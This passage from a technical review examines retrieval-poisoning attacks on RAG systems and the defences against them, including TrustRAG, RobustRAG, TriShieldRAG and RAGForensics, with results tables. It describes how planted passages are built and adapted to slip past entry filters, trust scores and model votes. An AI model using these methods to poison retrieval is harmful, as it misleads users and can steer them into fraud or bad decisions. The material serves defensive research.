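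Adding accurate text to the collection also worked well. The researchers made a medium and a large expansion of each dataset by adding passages with the right answers to the target questions. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with the medium expansion and 3% with the large one. The rate for CorruptRAG's more natural version fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. An operator can't copy this directly, because the researchers knew which questions to reinforce. But the result helps explain why the original collection is so easy to attack, because most of its questions retrieved only one passage with the right answer.

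The researchers also compared ten answering models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All were vulnerable, but Claude was much more resistant, especially to false answers. That protection is only relative, as Claude Sonnet 5's results in the stock-forecasting tests show.

### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

One of the trigger attacks, Phantom, failed completely against the undefended system, which answered 99% of the questions correctly. Adding a defence made the results worse. With rewording, the system gave the attacker's refusal to 30% of the questions. With TrustRAG, it never gave that refusal, but its accuracy fell to 82%.

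Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, designed a test to find this kind of harm. They took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, had Llama 3 8B answer them from five retrieved passages, and saved four answers to each question: with and without planted text, and in each case with and without the defence.

Let P be the share of attacked questions on which the attacker's answer disappears when the defence is switched on, and J the share on which it appears. The net reduction is

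N = P − J

Comparing attack success before and after a defence shows the net change, but not how many responses lost the attacker's answer and how many gained it. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 undefended responses. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of them and added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. With five planted passages per question, TrustRAG removed it from 65 responses and added it to one.

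A defence can also change the answers when nobody has planted false text. On genuine HotpotQA passages, the phrase the attacker chose as the false answer appeared in 17 responses without TrustRAG and 29 with it. Under attack, it appeared in 60 responses either way. A researcher who measures only the increase caused by the attack would get 43 without TrustRAG and 31 with it, and could wrongly conclude that TrustRAG weakened the attack.

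### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

These counts include every response that contains the attacker's phrase, even if the model rejects the claim. Dahal and Xiong read the responses to all 40 questions on which TrustRAG had changed the count. TrustRAG appeared to prevent the false answer on 20 of these questions, and had actually done so on 16. It appeared to introduce the false answer on the other 20, but had actually done so on only 6. On the remaining 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

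They then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each response endorsed the false answer. The table gives counts out of 100, with one planted passage per question. Dahal and Xiong adapted RobustRAG and TrustRAG to a common setup, so these are not exact tests of the original defenses.

| Defence | HotpotQA: phrase appears | HotpotQA: endorsed | Natural Questions: phrase appears | Natural Questions: endorsed |
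|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG's keyword version | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, the ranking of the keyword version and TrustRAG depends on the measure. The keyword version does slightly better if any mention counts, but TrustRAG does much better if only endorsement counts. The judge was uncertain about 9 to 13 responses in each group, so small differences mean little. Its definite verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 64 of 69 responses.

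In the DenialRAG tests, counting mentions may also have made AstuteRAG and TrustRAG look weaker than they were, because both can lead a model to discuss conflicting evidence.

Fewer endorsements don't necessarily mean more useful answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions without planted text, the judge couldn't decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. TrustRAG often gave long explanations, and Dahal and Xiong leave open whether it preserves answer quality when no text is planted.

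The instruction to be cautious made results worse on both measures. On HotpotQA, it raised endorsements from 35 to 61. A newer model might respond better, as newer models did to InstructRAG's instructions.

The keyword version may do poorly on HotpotQA because there are only five passages. With that few, a single planted passage can always get its keyword accepted under RobustRAG's original settings for short answers.

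Small errors in a test can affect the results as much as the defence does. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of each response from the keyword version. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, the attacker's phrase appeared in 23 of the saved first lines but in 60 of the full responses.

### How often defences face an adaptive attacker

All of these comparisons use attacks written before the researchers chose the defences. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and rated only 48 as low concern for adaptive testing. They rated 72 as high concern for uncertainty, because those papers gave single figures with no margin of error or repeated runs.

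Only 11 papers let the attacker ask several questions and adjust to the replies. Another 51 allowed one question, and 25 allowed none. Someone who plants text could ask repeated questions to check whether the text works, then revise it. The survey also covers privacy and copyright, so these counts aren't limited to research on planted text.

### The arithmetic of layers

An operator can add a second defence in case the first one fails. The chance that a planted text gets past three layers is

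Pr(all three miss) = Pr(1 misses) × Pr(2 misses | 1 missed) × Pr(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed)

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of planted texts by itself. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of planted texts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three layers rely on the same signal, a text that gets past one also gets past the others, so 10% get through, the same as with a single layer.

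Most systems should fall somewhere between these extremes. If texts that pass the first layer have a 50% chance of passing each of the other two, 2.5% pass all three. To find this combined rate, an operator needs to test the later layers on texts that have already passed the earlier ones, because it can't be worked out from the layers' separate miss rates.

Even a 0.1% miss rate may not be low enough, because an attacker can keep trying. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one text gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One text is often enough for the attack to succeed. In Dahal and Xiong's one-passage test on HotpotQA, a single planted passage was sufficient to produce the attacker's answer in 57 of the 60 responses that contained it.

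Each layer also adds its own errors. If three filters each independently reject 5% of genuine passages, together they reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With fewer genuine passages left, any planted passages that get through have more influence.

### Three layers that failed together

TriShieldRAG, which Mohanty and colleagues built and then attacked themselves, comes close to the extreme of shared failure. Its layers work as follows:

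1. An entry filter scores each document for repetitive wording, suspicious patterns and distance from the rest of the collection. It blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more.
2. A trust score ranks the retrieved passages, and the system drops those below 0.35.
3. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 each answer from the remaining passages, and at least two must agree. If they don't, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and takes one more vote.

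The trust score is

trust = 0.45 · provenance + 0.35 · agreement + 0.20 · relevance

where agreement measures how many words a passage shares with the other retrieved passages. Each part runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers planted five of PoisonedRAG's published texts for each question. In the fixed attack, each text began with the user's question. The adaptive attack left the question out and gave the document an ordinary title. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

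| Collection and attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The entry filter provided nearly all the protection against the fixed attack on Natural Questions. Repeating the question gave each planted text a score of exactly 0.5, just enough for the filter to block it. Without the question, all 500 texts passed.

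TriShieldRAG gives some protection if the attacker can choose whether to include the question and uses whichever version works better. On Natural Questions, that attacker would succeed 79% of the time without the defence and 62% with it, a drop of 17 points. The drop on HotpotQA is only 4 points. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the layers gave no protection against the adaptive attacker and did harm on Natural Questions. That is right when the same attack is compared with and without the defence, but leaving out the question also weakened the attack on the undefended system, from 79% to 56%.

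The other two layers failed together because both depend on the retrieved passages as a group. Planted texts that support the same false answer share many words, so they can get higher agreement scores than the genuine passages. On average, this began at a planted fraction of 0.21 on Natural Questions, 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS-MARCO. The researchers had expected 0.5 on all three, and the formula they proposed to explain the differences failed when they tested it.

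The vote didn't correct the error, because all three models received the same passages. With the entry filter bypassed, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when one of the five passages was planted, 42% when two were and 99% when all five were. Average agreement among the models was 0.94 with no planted passages and 0.96 with five. A system that requests help only when its models disagree would therefore rarely request it when every passage is false.

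The vote also caused errors when there was no attack. On 11 of 100 questions, the system discarded a genuine passage because it treated different phrasings of the same answer as disagreement between the models.

### The cases compared

The table lists a defence from each case and the signal it relies on. "Not tested" means the researchers didn't adapt the attack to that defence.

| Case and defence | Signal | Can the attacker control it? | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Cost |
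|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRAG: compressor | How useful the text seems | Yes | Protected against advertising and refusals, but did harm under silver noise and conflict | Not tested | An extra model step and lost details |
| PoisonedRAG: retrieving 50 passages | Share of genuine passages | Partly, by planting more | HotpotQA success fell from 99% to 41% | Success rose again with more planted texts | Ten times as much text to read |
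| Retrievers: added keyword score | Words shared with the question | Yes | Planted pairs retrieved fell from 19 of 50 to 0 of 50 | 25 of 25 retrieved, in a smaller collection | A second score; effect on ordinary searches not measured |
| Advanced models: instruction to be sceptical | The model's comparison of sources | Partly, through the false article | GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18% | Not tested | Extra searches |
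| Live AI search: blocking eight platforms | Which site published the text | Partly, by using another site | No exposure from those platforms | Not tested | About two fewer sources per report |
| RobustRAG: separate answers | Votes from individual passages | Only the votes of planted passages | Accuracy rose from 16% to 72% with one planted passage in ten | At least 38% accuracy, by proof, with one in ten | 1.16 to 3.65 times as slow |
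| TriShieldRAG: three layers | Wording, agreement and source labels | Mostly | Success fell from 79% to 1% | 62%, against 56% with no defence | Up to six model calls instead of one |

Using different signals isn't enough if the attacker controls all of them. An attacker can write text that raises both of a hybrid retriever's scores, and planted documents that supported one another usually got past Cordon-MAS's auditor.

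RobustRAG's separate answers are closer to being independent. But an attacker can still plant several passages, so the answers are independent only if different people control the sources.

Combining two defenses can add protection even against an attacker who knows about both, if evading one makes the attack easier for the other to stop. An attacker could plant a single text to avoid CleanBase, which flags groups of similar texts, but that text would have only one vote in RobustRAG. Planting enough texts to win the vote would risk forming a group that CleanBase could flag.

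Dahal and Xiong's results suggest another such pair. On HotpotQA, a detector that looked for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when one passage was planted per question, but none of 96 when five were planted. The five planted passages filled every place, leaving no genuine passages to create a gap. TrustRAG reduced endorsements in the five-passage case from 77 to 9.

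None of these studies reports a test of either pair. An attacker might still defeat the first pair by planting several texts that are less alike.

### Control over writing and provenance

Limiting who can add or edit documents doesn't require a filter to recognise false text. An outsider who can't write to a company's knowledge base can't plant text there, however fluent it is. This protects against outsiders better than another text filter would, but an employee with permission to edit can still plant text.

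Most tests of access control examine who may read documents, so they are only indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues cite one in which systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. In other tests, enforcing permissions inside the database stopped one customer's search from retrieving another's documents. An operator could apply the same principle to authorship by searching only documents from approved writers, instead of retrieving everything and lowering the scores of untrusted sources.

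TriShieldRAG shows how combining signals can waste a good provenance record. The researchers labelled the planted documents as untrusted and gave them a provenance value of 0.1, while ordinary documents got 0.5. A real system usually wouldn't know which documents to label. Yet even a correctly labelled planted passage could pass. With agreement of 0.6 and relevance of 0.8, its trust score would be

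0.45 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.415

which is above the limit of 0.35. Signals that the attacker controls can outweigh the warning from one that the attacker doesn't. A rule that excluded every untrusted document would avoid this, at the cost of losing true information from unknown sources.

Provenance checks also depend on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which defences for hybrid graph retrieval remained vulnerable when 5–10% of document labels were wrong. Even a correct label shows only who wrote or changed a document, not whether its contents are true.

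Open web search leaves an operator with less control, because anyone can publish a false page on a website of their own.

### Human review and limits on actions

A reviewer who checks independent sources provides different information than a second model reading the same passages. The closest measurement comes from the Synthetic Web test, where people answered with 93% accuracy despite the false article. They knew that some articles might be false and searched for the answers themselves, so the result is weak evidence that a reviewer who only reads a finished answer would do as well.

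Reviewing every answer would remove much of the benefit of an automatic system, so an operator has to choose which ones to review. Neither a model's confidence nor agreement between models is a reliable guide, so it seems safer to choose by how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. A payment, a medical decision or a change to a customer's account would need review even if confidence was high and the models agreed.

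Limiting what an answer can trigger reduces harm even when the false text goes undetected. A shopping agent could recommend any shop but need the user's approval before paying a new one. An airline's assistant could take phone numbers only from a list the airline maintains, so a planted help page couldn't supply one.

Suppose 5% of attacks on a shopping agent succeed, and each successful attack costs $1,000. The expected loss is $50 per attack. A spending limit of $50 would reduce the expected loss to $2.50, even if the success rate stayed the same. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than test results, because none of the defences in the table includes such a limit. A spending limit offers little protection when the answer itself does the harm, as with false medical advice.

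### Tracing planted text after a wrong answer

If planted text gets through every layer, an operator can still try to find and remove it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

1. The system retrieves the five passages closest to the user's question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage would lead to the reported answer, ignoring whether the passage is true.
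3. The system removes the passages that would, and searches again. It stops after finding at least five harmless passages.

RAGForensics starts from an answer already reported as wrong, so it only has to find text that supports that error. An ordinary filter must detect suspicious text without any information about the attacker's goal.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three datasets. It classified 97.4–99.6% of passages correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. It missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts in two adaptive attacks, in which the text claimed to support the correct answer or included that answer.

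Chen and colleagues later tested RAGForensics with three small language models as the judge. It detected 85–99% of attacks and took 5–17 seconds per question. The smaller models may explain some of the lower results. The researchers were also presenting a rival detector, which works before the system answers and doesn't need a user's report.

RAGForensics depends on somebody noticing the error. A traveller who calls a fraudulent support number may never connect the fraud with the chatbot that supplied the number. The method also can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers. SafeRAG's silver noise leaves no false statement to report.

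A dishonest report could lead the method to remove genuine documents. If someone reported "Sam Altman" as a wrong answer to the question about OpenAI's CEO, the judge would probably flag every passage that names him, because it is instructed to ignore the truth. Zhang and colleagues check whether a wrong answer came from planted text by removing the flagged passages and asking again. Removing true passages could also change the answer, so this check might confirm the false report. In their main experiments, every reported answer really was wrong. An operator could reduce this risk by having a person verify the reported error and review the flagged passages before deleting them.
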